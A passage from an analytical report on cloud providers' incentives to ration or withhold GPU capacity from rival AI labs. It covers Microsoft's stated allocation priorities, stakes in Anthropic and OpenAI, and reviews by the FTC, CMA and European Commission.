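| GPU idle, lab has no alternative (u = 1) | $1.80 | $3.25 | $1.00 |
| GPU idle, lab replaces 90% (u = 0.1) | $0.18 | $1.22 | $1.00 |
| In-house use worth $3, u = 1 | $4.80 | $3.25 | $1.00 |
| In-house use worth $3, u = 0.1 | $3.18 | $1.22 | $1.00 |

If the lab can replace 90% of the computing, the cloud gains more by supplying an idle GPU, with or without the revenue share and the stake. If the cloud has another use for the hour worth $3, it gains more by keeping the hour in all four cases, mostly because computing is scarce. Even if it took no customers from the lab, it would keep the hour in every case except the one where it has both the revenue share and the stake and the lab has no alternative.

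The most suspicious case, in which a cloud withholds an idle GPU from a lab with no alternative, should be rare. When one cloud has idle GPUs, others usually do too, so u is low. When u is high because chips are short everywhere, the cloud has a profitable use for its own chips, so v is also high. The main exception is a lab that has adapted its software to a chip only one provider offers, since it may be unable to switch even when chips are plentiful.

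The example also understates the cost of refusing when the cloud has already bought the GPU, because leaving it idle saves only electricity and upkeep. If that saving were $0.50 instead of $2, refusing would cost $2.50 in lost rental margin alone, and the cloud would supply the lab even without a stake.

### The four companies in the rule

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the hyperscalers use a lot of AI in their other services. That use determines v, and it differs a great deal among the four.

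| Provider and lab | In-house use for the hour (v) | Customers it could win from the lab (d and M) | Share in the lab's results (s and e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI | High: Gemini, Search | Many: Gemini and Search compete with ChatGPT | None known |
| Google and Anthropic | High | Many, mostly businesses | 13.4% stake, plus a cut of Google Cloud sales |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | High: Copilot | Many office users | About 27% stake, capped revenue share |
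| Microsoft and Anthropic | High | Many office users and programmers | Stake not public |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Lower | Fewer: Ergo is weak on the hardest work | 14.6% stake, plus a cut of Bedrock sales |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Lower | Fewer | A stake, plus a cut of Bedrock sales |
| Oracle and OpenAI | Close to zero | None | None known |

Every term on the left side of the rule is close to zero for Oracle, so it gains by supplying any lab whose rent covers Oracle's costs. It might prefer another tenant that pays more, but rivalry would not be the reason.

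Amazon has a modest motive to favour its own models. The OECD notes that the lead among AI models has changed repeatedly, and a customer who can't get Claude would probably move to GPT-6 or Gemini before Ergo. If d were 0.1 instead of 0.3, refusing to rent out an idle hour would bring Amazon at most $0.60, less than the margin from renting it.

On the invented figures, Google would profit from refusing OpenAI an idle hour of computing if OpenAI could not replace at least 56% of it. For Anthropic, the threshold rises to 68% because Google has a 13.4% share of Anthropic's profit, without counting Google's cut of Claude sales. Both labs buy from several clouds, so in normal times the share they could not replace is probably well below either threshold.

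Microsoft would lose the most by refusing OpenAI, but the cap on the revenue share reduces the loss. Suppose OpenAI receives $8 and pays $3 in rent, $1.60 in revenue share to Microsoft and $1 in other costs, leaving a profit of $2.40. After the cap, OpenAI keeps the $1.60, its profit rises to $4, and Microsoft's 27% of that is $1.08. Refusing would then cost Microsoft $2.08, still more than the $1.80 it could gain. If OpenAI will reach the cap anyway, $2.08 is already roughly the right figure, because a sale lost today only delays payments that Microsoft will receive later.

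The rule probably understates the value of a stake, because it counts only the profit from one hour, while investors value a lab by the growth they expect. At the value Amazon gave its Anthropic holding in September, a 1% fall would cost Amazon about $2.4 billion, which gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied with chips.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that labs are dangerously dependent on investors that also supply their computing. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that exchanging cloud services for shares ties the most promising labs to the companies they might otherwise displace. Under the rule, a stake protects the lab's supply. The stake may still be bad for customers, because a cloud provider that owns part of a lab gains less from undercutting it.

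A stake is also a weaker tie than a merger. Hart and Tirole treat a merger as formally the same as an agreement to share profits, but note that an independent company can hide its profits, for example by overpaying a supplier that its owners have an interest in. Revenue is harder to hide, so a revenue share gives more reliable protection than a profit share. Most research on foreclosure concerns full mergers, but Spiegel (2013) observes that companies often buy only part of a supplier or customer.

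Neither tie matters much when v is high. Google and Microsoft both have more demand than they can serve, and in the example, a provider with a $3 use for the hour does better to keep it, whatever it owns. The customers at stake may be users of applications more than buyers of models. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) places the danger in applications, because a company that prices aggressively while businesses are choosing their AI tools can keep those customers after better tools appear. That would make M larger for Microsoft in Excel than for Amazon on Bedrock.

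### Contracts, reputation and slower service

The rule considers a single decision and ignores what comes before or after it. Under the labs' long contracts, a cloud that failed to deliver could owe damages or lose the customer, so the rule applies mainly to new orders and renewals, and u may have changed by the time those come up. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes a possible pattern called "open early, closed late", in which a provider offers generous terms until customers have built their software around its service, then gives them just enough to keep them from leaving.

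A refusal can also drive away other customers. In the example without a stake, refusing an idle hour gains the cloud $0.80. If other customers responded by moving one hour of their own work elsewhere, the cloud would lose $1, more than it gained. Rey and Tirole use this risk to explain why AT&T, the American telephone company, gave up its equipment business in 1995. Regional telephone companies bought much of its equipment and were about to compete with it in telephone service, so they might have switched to other manufacturers for fear that AT&T would favour itself. Amazon faces a similar risk, because AWS's backlog depends heavily on both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each would see how it treated the other.

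A cloud could instead keep supplying the lab but serve it badly, for example by delivering the newest chips late or repairing faults slowly, and still collect the rent. Suppose poor service drove away a tenth of the customers that one hour serves. On the invented figures, the cloud would gain $0.18 from those who switched to its own product. It would lose nothing if it had no stake in the lab, but with the revenue share and the stake it would lose about $0.22, slightly more than it gained. A stake can therefore discourage bad service as well as refusal.

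Besanson's formal model of bad service agrees with the rule. In the model, a company sells access to its AI model to makers of applications and also sells an application of its own. Its rivals get worse service when its own margin is high and when the quality of the AI matters a lot to customers. The gap in service narrows if rivals can leave easily. It also narrows if access is expensive, because the company then loses more when a rival leaves.

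The paper's figures for individual companies are much less reliable. It puts Google's gap at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest of the four companies it compares. But with the paper's inputs for Google (0.8 for the importance of AI quality, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals), its formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. It also says that Microsoft has no model of its own, a claim that has been out of date since 2025.

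Bad service is hard to prove. Besanson suggests sending the same requests through a company's own application and its public API at the same time of day for months. Even then, the application may be faster for legitimate reasons, such as stored answers or extra tools. Before Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson lists several innocent explanations that would have looked the same from outside, including a shortage of capacity during a training run. A lab that rents raw machines can check its service more easily than those developers could, because it can measure the speed of each chip and network link against its contract.

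### What a supplier learns about its customers

A cloud that supplies a lab also learns about the lab's plans. An order for a very large cluster suggests when the lab will start training its next model and roughly how large it will be. A cloud that sells the finished model sees how fast demand grows, which customers switch to it and what they pay, which is part of what Anthropic warned about in its prospectus.

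A cloud could use this information to compete with a lab without reading customers' messages. If Amazon saw that banks on Bedrock were moving one kind of work to Claude, it could train Ergo for that work or offer those banks a discount. Google could bring forward a Gemini release if it knew when a rival's training run would finish. The cloud gets this information only while it supplies the lab, so the rule should include its value in what the cloud loses by refusing. The information makes a cloud more willing to supply a lab, but it can also make relying on that cloud riskier for the lab.

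Labs can limit what any one cloud learns by spreading their orders across several providers, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. Anthropic can also sell Claude through a service it runs itself, though the cloud provider still sees the bill. Suppliers can reassure customers by building internal barriers. Rey and Tirole mention Nokia, which put the software it supplied to rival phone makers into a separate division behind a "Chinese wall" so that its own phone business had no special access.

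A barrier between a company's cloud and model teams is weakest near the top, where the same people make decisions about both data centres and models. At Amazon, DeSantis is responsible for both Ergo and Annapurna, and Annapurna's chip designers take advice from Anthropic's engineers. Amazon may, however, have strict rules about what the two groups can share.

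## Who gets computing power when there is not enough

An AI lab cannot see how its cloud provider decides who gets new chips. Investors learn a little more, because each chip a provider keeps for its own products lowers its cloud revenue, and executives have to explain the lower revenue. Microsoft has explained the most, while Google, Amazon and Oracle have talked about shortages but said much less about how they divide their chips.

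### Microsoft's order

When Microsoft was short of computing capacity, it first met the growing demand for its own products, such as Copilot in its office software, its security tools and GitHub Copilot. It also gave priority to its researchers and product engineers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had no exact figure for the revenue Azure was losing because of the shortage, but she said Azure probably bore most of the loss (Microsoft's October 2025 call). Hood said the main shortage in recent years had been of buildings and power rather than chips, so Microsoft could not solve it just by buying more GPUs.

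Microsoft (2026) was more explicit in its January earnings call. Hood told investors to treat Microsoft's Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", meaning a forecast of what Azure could sell with the chips it was given. Microsoft first allocates capacity to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and Azure's customers get "the remainder". Hood said Azure would have grown "over 40" percent if it had received every GPU that came online between July and December 2025. It grew 39% in the December quarter, or 38% at constant exchange rates.

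Nadella defended the order on the same call. He said a new Copilot subscriber deserved as much attention as a new Azure customer, and that Microsoft wanted the mix of businesses with the highest value over the time customers stay. He also counted computing for research as an investment. Microsoft planned to use its new Maia 200 chips for its in-house model team as well as for Copilot and Foundry.

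### What the gap measures

Judging by the revenue figures that Microsoft has published since, Azure earned about $17 billion in the December quarter of 2024, so each percentage point of growth a year later was worth about $170 million. Microsoft therefore gave up at least $170 million of Azure revenue in that later quarter if Hood was comparing "over 40" with 39%, or at least $340 million if she was comparing it with 38%.

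That gap is only a minimum and could easily be larger, because "over 40" could mean 41% or 50%. Microsoft spent roughly $42 billion on GPUs, other processors and similar equipment in those six months. If it used $10 billion of that for Copilot and research, renting out that equipment instead, at the rate implied by Oracle's contract with OpenAI, would have brought in nearly $800 million a quarter and added between four and five points to Azure's growth. Chips that arrived late in the quarter would have added less.

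The gap measures the revenue Azure missed, not the loss to Microsoft as a whole. Copilot earned money from the same GPUs, and Microsoft reported most of that money in another part of its accounts. The comparison also uses an extreme case in which Copilot and the researchers got no new GPUs. No company with a fast-growing AI product would do that, even if it had no wish to harm anyone. Hood's figure also leaves out the GPUs that Copilot was already using before July 2025.

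It also doesn't show which customers went without computing power. Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies. Some of the sales Azure missed would have been to banks, shops and software firms that don't compete with Copilot.

Large labs may be better protected than these customers. Hood said in January that customers had already signed contracts for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, covering most of the chips' useful life and, for some of the largest customers, all of it. Microsoft can't give those GPUs to Copilot without breaking a contract, but companies that rent by the hour don't have that protection. Microsoft's order of priority therefore probably matters most when it plans purchases and when it allocates chips that nobody has booked.

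### More for customers during 2026

If the forecast for Azure reflects the capacity Microsoft plans to give it, the amount by which Azure beats the forecast roughly indicates how much extra capacity Azure received. The growth rates in the table exclude exchange rate effects.

| Quarter | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Microsoft's main explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | About 37% | 38% | Efficiency gains let it move some capacity to Azure |
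| January to March 2026 | 37% to 38% | 39% | New capacity arrived earlier in the quarter |
| April to June 2026 | 39% to 40% | 43% | Efficiency gains, earlier delivery, GitHub Copilot usage |
| July to September 2026 | About 45% | 48% | Strong Foundry sales, more revenue from ordinary processors |

GitHub Copilot makes the table harder to interpret. In July Microsoft counted its usage fees as part of Azure's growth, so a product that was among the first to get computing power was also raising the revenue of Azure, which was last in line. By October Microsoft had reorganised its accounts and reported GitHub Copilot with its office software.

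The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. The company first expected relief in the financial year that began in July 2025, but by October it expected to be short until at least June 2026, Foley (2025) noted in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*. Foley added that the effect on Azure's customers was unclear. In April 2026 Microsoft moved the date again, to at least the end of the year. When an analyst asked Hood for a general framework for dividing new capacity between Microsoft's own products and its customers, she didn't give one and said she expected the pressure between the two to persist.

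In July Hood said that customers had quickly bought the extra capacity Azure found. She also cited spot prices, the day's rates for computing rented at short notice, as a sign of the shortage.

Customers gained most clearly in the September quarter. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, attributes this to more efficient use of GPUs, higher revenue per token, and additional capacity allocated to customers. According to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), Hood said that engineers had freed capacity for Foundry, but that demand still exceeded supply. Foundry grew even though some of the companies that rent GPUs to Microsoft delivered late, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Microsoft now expects the delayed GPUs in the first half of 2027.

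Microsoft does not seem to have changed its order of priority to achieve this. It said it had raised the amount of Copilot work its machines could do by more than 50% in a quarter, while Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50%. If each user asked for about as much as before, Copilot could have served them all on the same chips, leaving new ones for cloud customers. But automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July, so each user was probably asking for more.

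Using GPUs for Foundry had also become more profitable. Revenue per token had risen, and since April Microsoft has no longer had to share revenue from OpenAI's models with OpenAI. A company that only wanted the best return would have sent more chips to Foundry at that point, even though Foundry sells models from Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft also chooses among customers. In October 2025 an analyst suggested to Nadella that another hyperscaler had taken business that belonged to Microsoft, probably meaning Oracle's contract with OpenAI. Nadella replied that he did not want a long-term business in which customers bought accelerators and little else, because a cloud also earns money from storage and ordinary computing. A year later he was still dismissive of growth from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity", CRN reported, but he would take large orders "as long as the pricing is right".

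### Google: about half for Cloud

Google Cloud's growth slowed from 35% to 30% in the last quarter of 2024. In February 2025 Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told analysts that the company had ended the year with more demand than capacity. She did not say how much of the slowdown the shortage had caused.

In April 2026, Pichai said at Google's cloud conference that just over half of the company's investment in computing for machine learning that year would go to the Cloud business. Later that month, he told investors that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. Unlike Hood, he did not express the loss as a growth rate.

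Google Cloud's customers include Anthropic, which rents TPUs, and companies that pay for Gemini through an API. Google could therefore give half of its new computing power to Cloud and still favour Gemini within that half. The other half has to serve Search, YouTube, advertising, the Gemini app and Google DeepMind's research, and Google has not published how it divides capacity among them.

Some evidence suggests that Google does not simply give Gemini all the computing power it needs. Pichai said in July that Google was short of capacity to serve its own models, at a time when it was also supplying Anthropic and running some of OpenAI's services. If Google were mainly trying to hold back rival labs, it could have served Gemini's users first and made the labs wait, though its contracts may have prevented that. Google Cloud's revenue has since doubled in a year, so the shortage has slowed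 Cloud much less than Ashkenazi's remark might have suggested.

### Amazon: shortages on Bedrock and in its own shops

Jassy told investors in February 2025 that AWS could have been growing faster without capacity constraints. He blamed slow chip deliveries and limits on electricity, among other things.

Some customers moved work to other providers because of shortages. In November 2025 Business Insider reported on an internal Amazon document that described critical capacity shortages on Bedrock, Amazon's model catalogue. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had moved a project worth about $10 million to Google Cloud because AWS could not offer it enough capacity. The amount is small for AWS, but Epic is a long-standing customer. Shortages on Bedrock affect customers through quotas, which limit how many requests or tokens each customer can send per minute. If its quota is too low, a customer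 may be unable to launch finished software even with a contract and a budget in place.

Epic makes games, so it is hard to see how Amazon could have gained by refusing it. Amazon lost the sale to a rival cloud.

Amazon has not said publicly how it ranks Nova, Anthropic, OpenAI and ordinary customers. Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April 2026, while Nova lagged behind the leading models, which suggests Amazon came closer to favouring Anthropic than its own model. Supplying Anthropic may even have made Bedrock's shortage worse, because companies that use Claude on Bedrock need some of the same kinds of chip as Anthropic itself.

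Amazon's retail business also ran short of GPUs in 2024 and delayed some projects, Business Insider reported in April 2025. Amazon responded with Project Greenland, which pooled the retail teams' GPUs and made each team apply for them. Managers wrote in its guidelines that GPUs were too valuable to hand out first come, first served, and that the expected return should decide who got them. This is unusually direct evidence of a company rationing chips by profit, but it concerns only Amazon's own teams and doesn't show whether AWS would take a GPU from a customer if a retail team could earn more with it.

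In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that two large customers had wanted to buy all of the year's capacity on Amazon's Graviton processors. Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Graviton is an ordinary processor rather than an accelerator, but agents use ordinary processors too, for example to run the code that a model writes.

### Oracle: large orders and long contracts

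Oracle, by contrast, tried to meet a similar request. Larry Ellison, its founder and chairman, told analysts in June 2025 that a customer had asked for all the capacity Oracle had, anywhere in the world, and that Oracle had moved things around to provide as much as it could. At the time, Oracle was also turning some customers away or asking them to wait.

Oracle has no AI product like Copilot or Gemini to put ahead of its cloud customers, so it mostly has to rank those customers by how much they will pay, how long they will stay and what contracts they have already signed. Customers who bring their own chips or pay in advance have a claim on the machines they paid for, and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI gives it a reason to finish OpenAI's sites first.

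A small customer can therefore lose its computing power even at a cloud that has no AI model of its own to protect from competition. Oracle's renewal prices were 20% higher last summer, and a startup that could not afford them would have lost its GPUs to a customer that could, even if Oracle had no opinion of the startup's product.

### What shortage means for small customers

Startups, universities and small companies experience the shortage mainly as quotas, waiting lists, long contracts and higher prices. A lab that orders a gigawatt can negotiate a delivery date and take legal action if the cloud provider misses it, while a startup usually chooses from what is available on the provider's website.

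One way to get GPUs during a shortage is to reserve them. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which let a customer book a group of GPUs for a fixed period and pay in advance. In January 2026, AWS raised the price by about 15%. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, so a two-week training run on one machine rose from about $11,600 to $13,400. AWS sets Capacity Block prices according to supply and demand, and it had cut many of its GPU prices by up to 45% seven months earlier. The increase is therefore better evidence of a tighter market than of record GPU prices.

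A reservation helps a team that knows what it will run and when. It is less useful for a startup whose app might have a thousand or a hundred thousand users next month. If the startup reserves too little, its users wait, and if it reserves too much, it pays for idle machines. Large companies have the same problem but can usually move spare capacity to another project.

Microsoft has moved some of its products towards charging by use. GitHub Copilot switched in June 2026, and since 1 December Microsoft has turned on usage billing by default for the small-business version of Copilot, for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the resellers who manage these licences can set it to zero. Microsoft says this ties the price to the value customers get. Usage billing also discourages heavy use while computing power is scarce, though Microsoft would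 probably want it anyway, since agents can cost far more to run than a flat fee covers.

Nadella's preference for many customers over a few very large ones should help smaller firms. Foundry had more than 120,000 customers in October, up from 100,000 in July, so Microsoft was still accepting new ones. These figures don't show how much capacity each customer wanted or how long it waited, and revenue growth could have come mostly from the largest users.

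Many university researchers were short of computing power even before the latest shortage. When Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in 2024, about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Many academics queue for a cluster that their university shares among departments. The main cause is a lack of money rather than hyperscalers favouring other customers, but higher prices make the problem worse because a grant won last year buys fewer GPU-hours this year.

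### Profit or rivalry

Microsoft may put Copilot ahead of Azure customers because a GPU earns more running Copilot. Or it may do so partly to keep computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies whose products compete with Copilot. In either case, customers would see Copilot grow while Azure has a waiting list.

Under the previous section's rule for a single GPU-hour, the first explanation is enough if Copilot earns more from the hour than Microsoft would earn by renting it out, not counting customers taken from a rival. If Copilot earned less, Microsoft would need another reason to keep the hour. Copilot might soon become more profitable, or Microsoft might expect to win customers from a lab that could not get the computing power.

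| Evidence | If the provider wants the best return | If it wants to weaken a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and ordinary companies ask for the same chips on the same terms | Both wait about as long | The lab waits longer |
| A lab offers more than the chips earn in-house | The lab gets them | The provider still refuses |
| Chips become plentiful | The refusals stop | The refusals continue while chips stand idle |
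| The provider launches a model that competes with the lab's | The lab's service stays the same unless the new model needs its chips | The lab's service gets worse, even with chips to spare |
| Managers record why they made a decision | They compare returns | They discuss the effect on the lab |

None of these tests is perfect. A lab might wait longer than a bank because it wants 100,000 GPUs in one building and the bank wants 50. Microsoft might refuse a high bid because it fears the lab cannot pay for the full contract, or because it has promised the chips to someone else. A convincing pattern would require several cases that all pointed the same way.

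The public evidence so far fits the search for profit better than an attempt to harm rival AI labs. Microsoft said it would accept large orders at the right price, and it sent spare capacity to Foundry, where it sells OpenAI's models alongside its own. Amazon supplied Anthropic with an enormous number of chips and lost a games company as a customer because it lacked capacity. Google's own models were also short of computing power. Customers also wait at Oracle, which has nothing to gain from harming a lab. Executives have an incentive to describe their decisions as good business, so their actions are better evidence than their explanations.

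Research is the hardest case to judge. The computing that Microsoft gives its MAI team earns almost nothing today, and much of its value lies in making Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. A better MAI model would take business from both. This is ordinary competition, and a company would spend money on it even if it had no wish to obstruct its rivals. Comparing this quarter's margins can't settle whether Microsoft is trying to obstruct them, because it can justify almost any amount of research computing by what it might earn in five years.

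The companies have not published the most useful numbers, which are the margin on a GPU-hour in each in-house product, the price each refused customer offered, and the dates on which the provider promised and delivered capacity. The labs have some of this information, because OpenAI has bought from all four providers and Anthropic from three. OpenAI could compare how late each provider was in delivering the same generation of Nvidia chips, using Oracle as the baseline. It would have to account for delays in buildings and power connections, and for the GPUs that Microsoft itself is waiting to receive from other companies.

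## What competition authorities and courts have found

Competition authorities can order companies to hand over contracts and internal documents that investors and customers never see. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have used these powers on the cloud providers since 2023. None has ruled that a provider broke the law by investing in or supplying an AI lab. Most never reached that question, and the British authority closed its cases on the labs without deciding whether the deals cause harm.

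### What the FTC's staff read

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to supply information about their partnerships. It used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They took no position on whether the deals were legal, and they blacked out so much that readers often can't tell which company a passage describes.

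The staff described equity stakes, revenue shares and minimum spending, about which more detail has since become public. They also found terms that outsiders had not known about. At least one lab had to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as in its own API, so it could not release a new model by itself first. New Claude models now usually reach Anthropic's own service before Bedrock, so that clause either has lapsed or never applied to Amazon and Anthropic.

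At least one cloud provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment in an AI lab and the lab's commitment to spend on cloud services. But the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one provider listed the lab's large cloud order first among its reasons for the partnership. One provider also thought it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab defaulted.

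The staff named three possible harms. A cloud provider might limit the computing power it sells to its partner lab's rivals. The contracts might make it too expensive for the lab to change providers. The provider might also use what it learns from the lab to build competing products.

There is little evidence for the first harm. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs and hoarding them. Both documents describe a shortage, but neither shows a provider turning away a lab because the lab competed with a partner.

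In discussing switching costs, the staff noted that OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and its public code still recorded the move 17 months later. OpenAI was a small organisation then, and today's labs have software for several kinds of chip.

The third concern has the best support, because the documents show providers collecting the information. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another called its partnership a "bridge until our own model is competitive". One document described working with a lab as a "multi-year crystal ball" for judging what AI infrastructure would need. One company recorded the risk that a cloud partner would "clone" a lab's research. The labs may have agreed to much of this in return for money and chips, and the staff did not establish that any provider broke its contract.

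When the FTC began its study, Microsoft responded that partnerships between independent companies promote competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the staff's work only in part, and Melissa Holyoak, another Republican commissioner, joined the statement. Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later.

### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

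Ferguson nevertheless continued a separate investigation of Microsoft that the FTC had opened in the last weeks of the Biden administration (Fortune, 2025). Unlike the study, the investigation can lead to a lawsuit. The FTC demanded information dating back to 2016 about Microsoft's AI business. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *FTC Expands Microsoft Antitrust Investigation Under Trump Administration* (2025), investigators want to know whether the OpenAI investment gives Microsoft an unfair advantage and why Microsoft cut funding for its own AI projects.

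A cloud provider's investment in an AI lab could reduce competition in a different way from a refusal to supply. If Microsoft stopped developing models because it owned part of OpenAI, customers lost a possible competitor even though OpenAI got all the chips it wanted. The FTC's staff read of a meeting at which executives of one provider, whose name is redacted, agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI after investing in a lab. Microsoft has since launched the MAI models, so any such effect has at least weakened.

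Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* reported in February 2026 that the FTC had sent formal demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Many of the questions concerned software licensing. The FTC has not publicly brought charges or closed the case.

### Britain's test for a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the partnerships were mergers. It can investigate only a "relevant merger situation", which requires one company to gain a new level of control over another. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the levels are, from lowest to highest, material influence over a company's policy, de facto control, and legal control, which is normally a majority of the votes. In 2024, the business also had to have annual UK sales above £70 million, or the merger had to create or enlarge a 25% share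 of some market.

The CMA reviewed five AI partnerships, which the law firm Weil lists.

| Partnership | Decision | Qualified as a merger? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Microsoft hired most of the team; the CMA then cleared the deal |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
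| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Material influence since 2019, but no move to de facto control |

Anthropic was too small for the CMA to review Amazon's investment, so the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over it. The threshold has since risen to £100 million of UK turnover, but Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and at that rate it would meet the threshold with less than 1% of its annual sales in the UK. The CMA could not reopen the old deal because of those sales. It would have to find that a later step, such as Amazon's new investments, gave Amazon influence it did not have before, which is harder because Amazon's shares carry no votes.

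The Microsoft case took longer. The CMA invited comments in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It formally opened a merger inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA accepted that Microsoft had gained certain rights over OpenAI but did not think Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

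The CMA thought that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but it could not examine the effects because the influence was not new. It normally has four months to act after a completed merger becomes public, so the deadline for reviewing the 2019 step had probably long passed. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that the decision took "the recent changes" into account, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. Those presumably included Microsoft's loss, six weeks earlier, of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI.

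The CMA said its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise", according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Campaigners at Foxglove criticised the outcome. The CMA's Amazon and Google decisions also do not establish that those deals raise no competition concerns, because officials never compared prices, service or innovation with and without them.

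### Why merger law fits these deals badly

Under merger law, authorities examine who controls a company after a particular deal. This test works well for acquisitions, because the two companies stop competing on a known date and seldom separate again. The European Commission applied a similar test to Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

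A cloud provider can have strong influence over a lab without controlling it in this sense. Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for chips, even though neither has voting rights in the company. A commitment to buy services, however large, is not normally a merger. The investments also arrive in instalments, and there may be no single instalment that looks like a change of control.

The contracts change faster than authorities can review them. The CMA spent fifteen months reviewing the Microsoft partnership, and the companies replaced the terms it had examined less than eight months after its decision. The size thresholds are also a problem because they depend on current sales, and an AI lab may have low sales when investors first gain influence.

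American law reaches further in one respect, because the Clayton Act can block even the purchase of a minority stake if it may substantially lessen competition. But companies generally have to notify the authorities in advance only when they buy voting shares, so Amazon and Google could invest billions in Anthropic without notifying them.

There are good reasons for these limits. A lab needs money and chips quickly, and a merger review of every large supply contract would delay both. A stake can also make a cloud provider more willing to supply a lab. The FTC staff's concerns were mostly about contracts and information, which other kinds of law can address.

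| Kind of law | What the authority or plaintiff has to show | Where it has come up |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | A deal changed who controls a company and may harm competition | The CMA's five reviews |
| Law on agreements | A contract restricts competition | ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit |
| Law on monopolies | A powerful company used its position unlawfully | Google search case; FTC investigation of Microsoft |
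| Rules for large platforms | A service is important enough to need standing rules | EU and UK cloud inquiries |

The law on agreements and monopolies usually applies after a company has acted, and cases can take years. Rules for large platforms apply in advance, but authorities must first decide which services the rules cover.

### The British and European cloud inquiries

An independent CMA panel investigated the whole British cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025, separately from any merger review. National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reports that Microsoft and AWS together took as much as 70% of customers' spending. The panel found technical and commercial barriers to switching. It also found that Microsoft's software licences gave customers a reason to run Microsoft's programs on Azure, which made it harder for AWS and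 Google to compete.

City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reported that the CMA thought AI's influence on cloud competition was still limited but would grow, partly because of the close ties between cloud providers and model developers. Microsoft and AWS rejected the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. Microsoft argued that AI was already changing the market quickly and complained that the recommendations left out Google.

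The panel recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue this for now. Tech Policy Press reported that Amazon and Microsoft instead made non-binding commitments on interoperability and egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called the decision a surprise and expected it to raise doubts about whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

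The CMA chose instead to investigate Microsoft's business software, starting in May, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. These investigations normally last nine months, so a decision should come in early 2027. This one is more relevant to in-house models than the cloud inquiry was, because Microsoft chooses which model answers a user in Excel.

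The EU is considering whether to regulate the clouds themselves under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers and a third into whether the act suits cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Neither cloud meets the act's numerical thresholds, which are based partly on user numbers and so fit a social network better than a service that companies buy.

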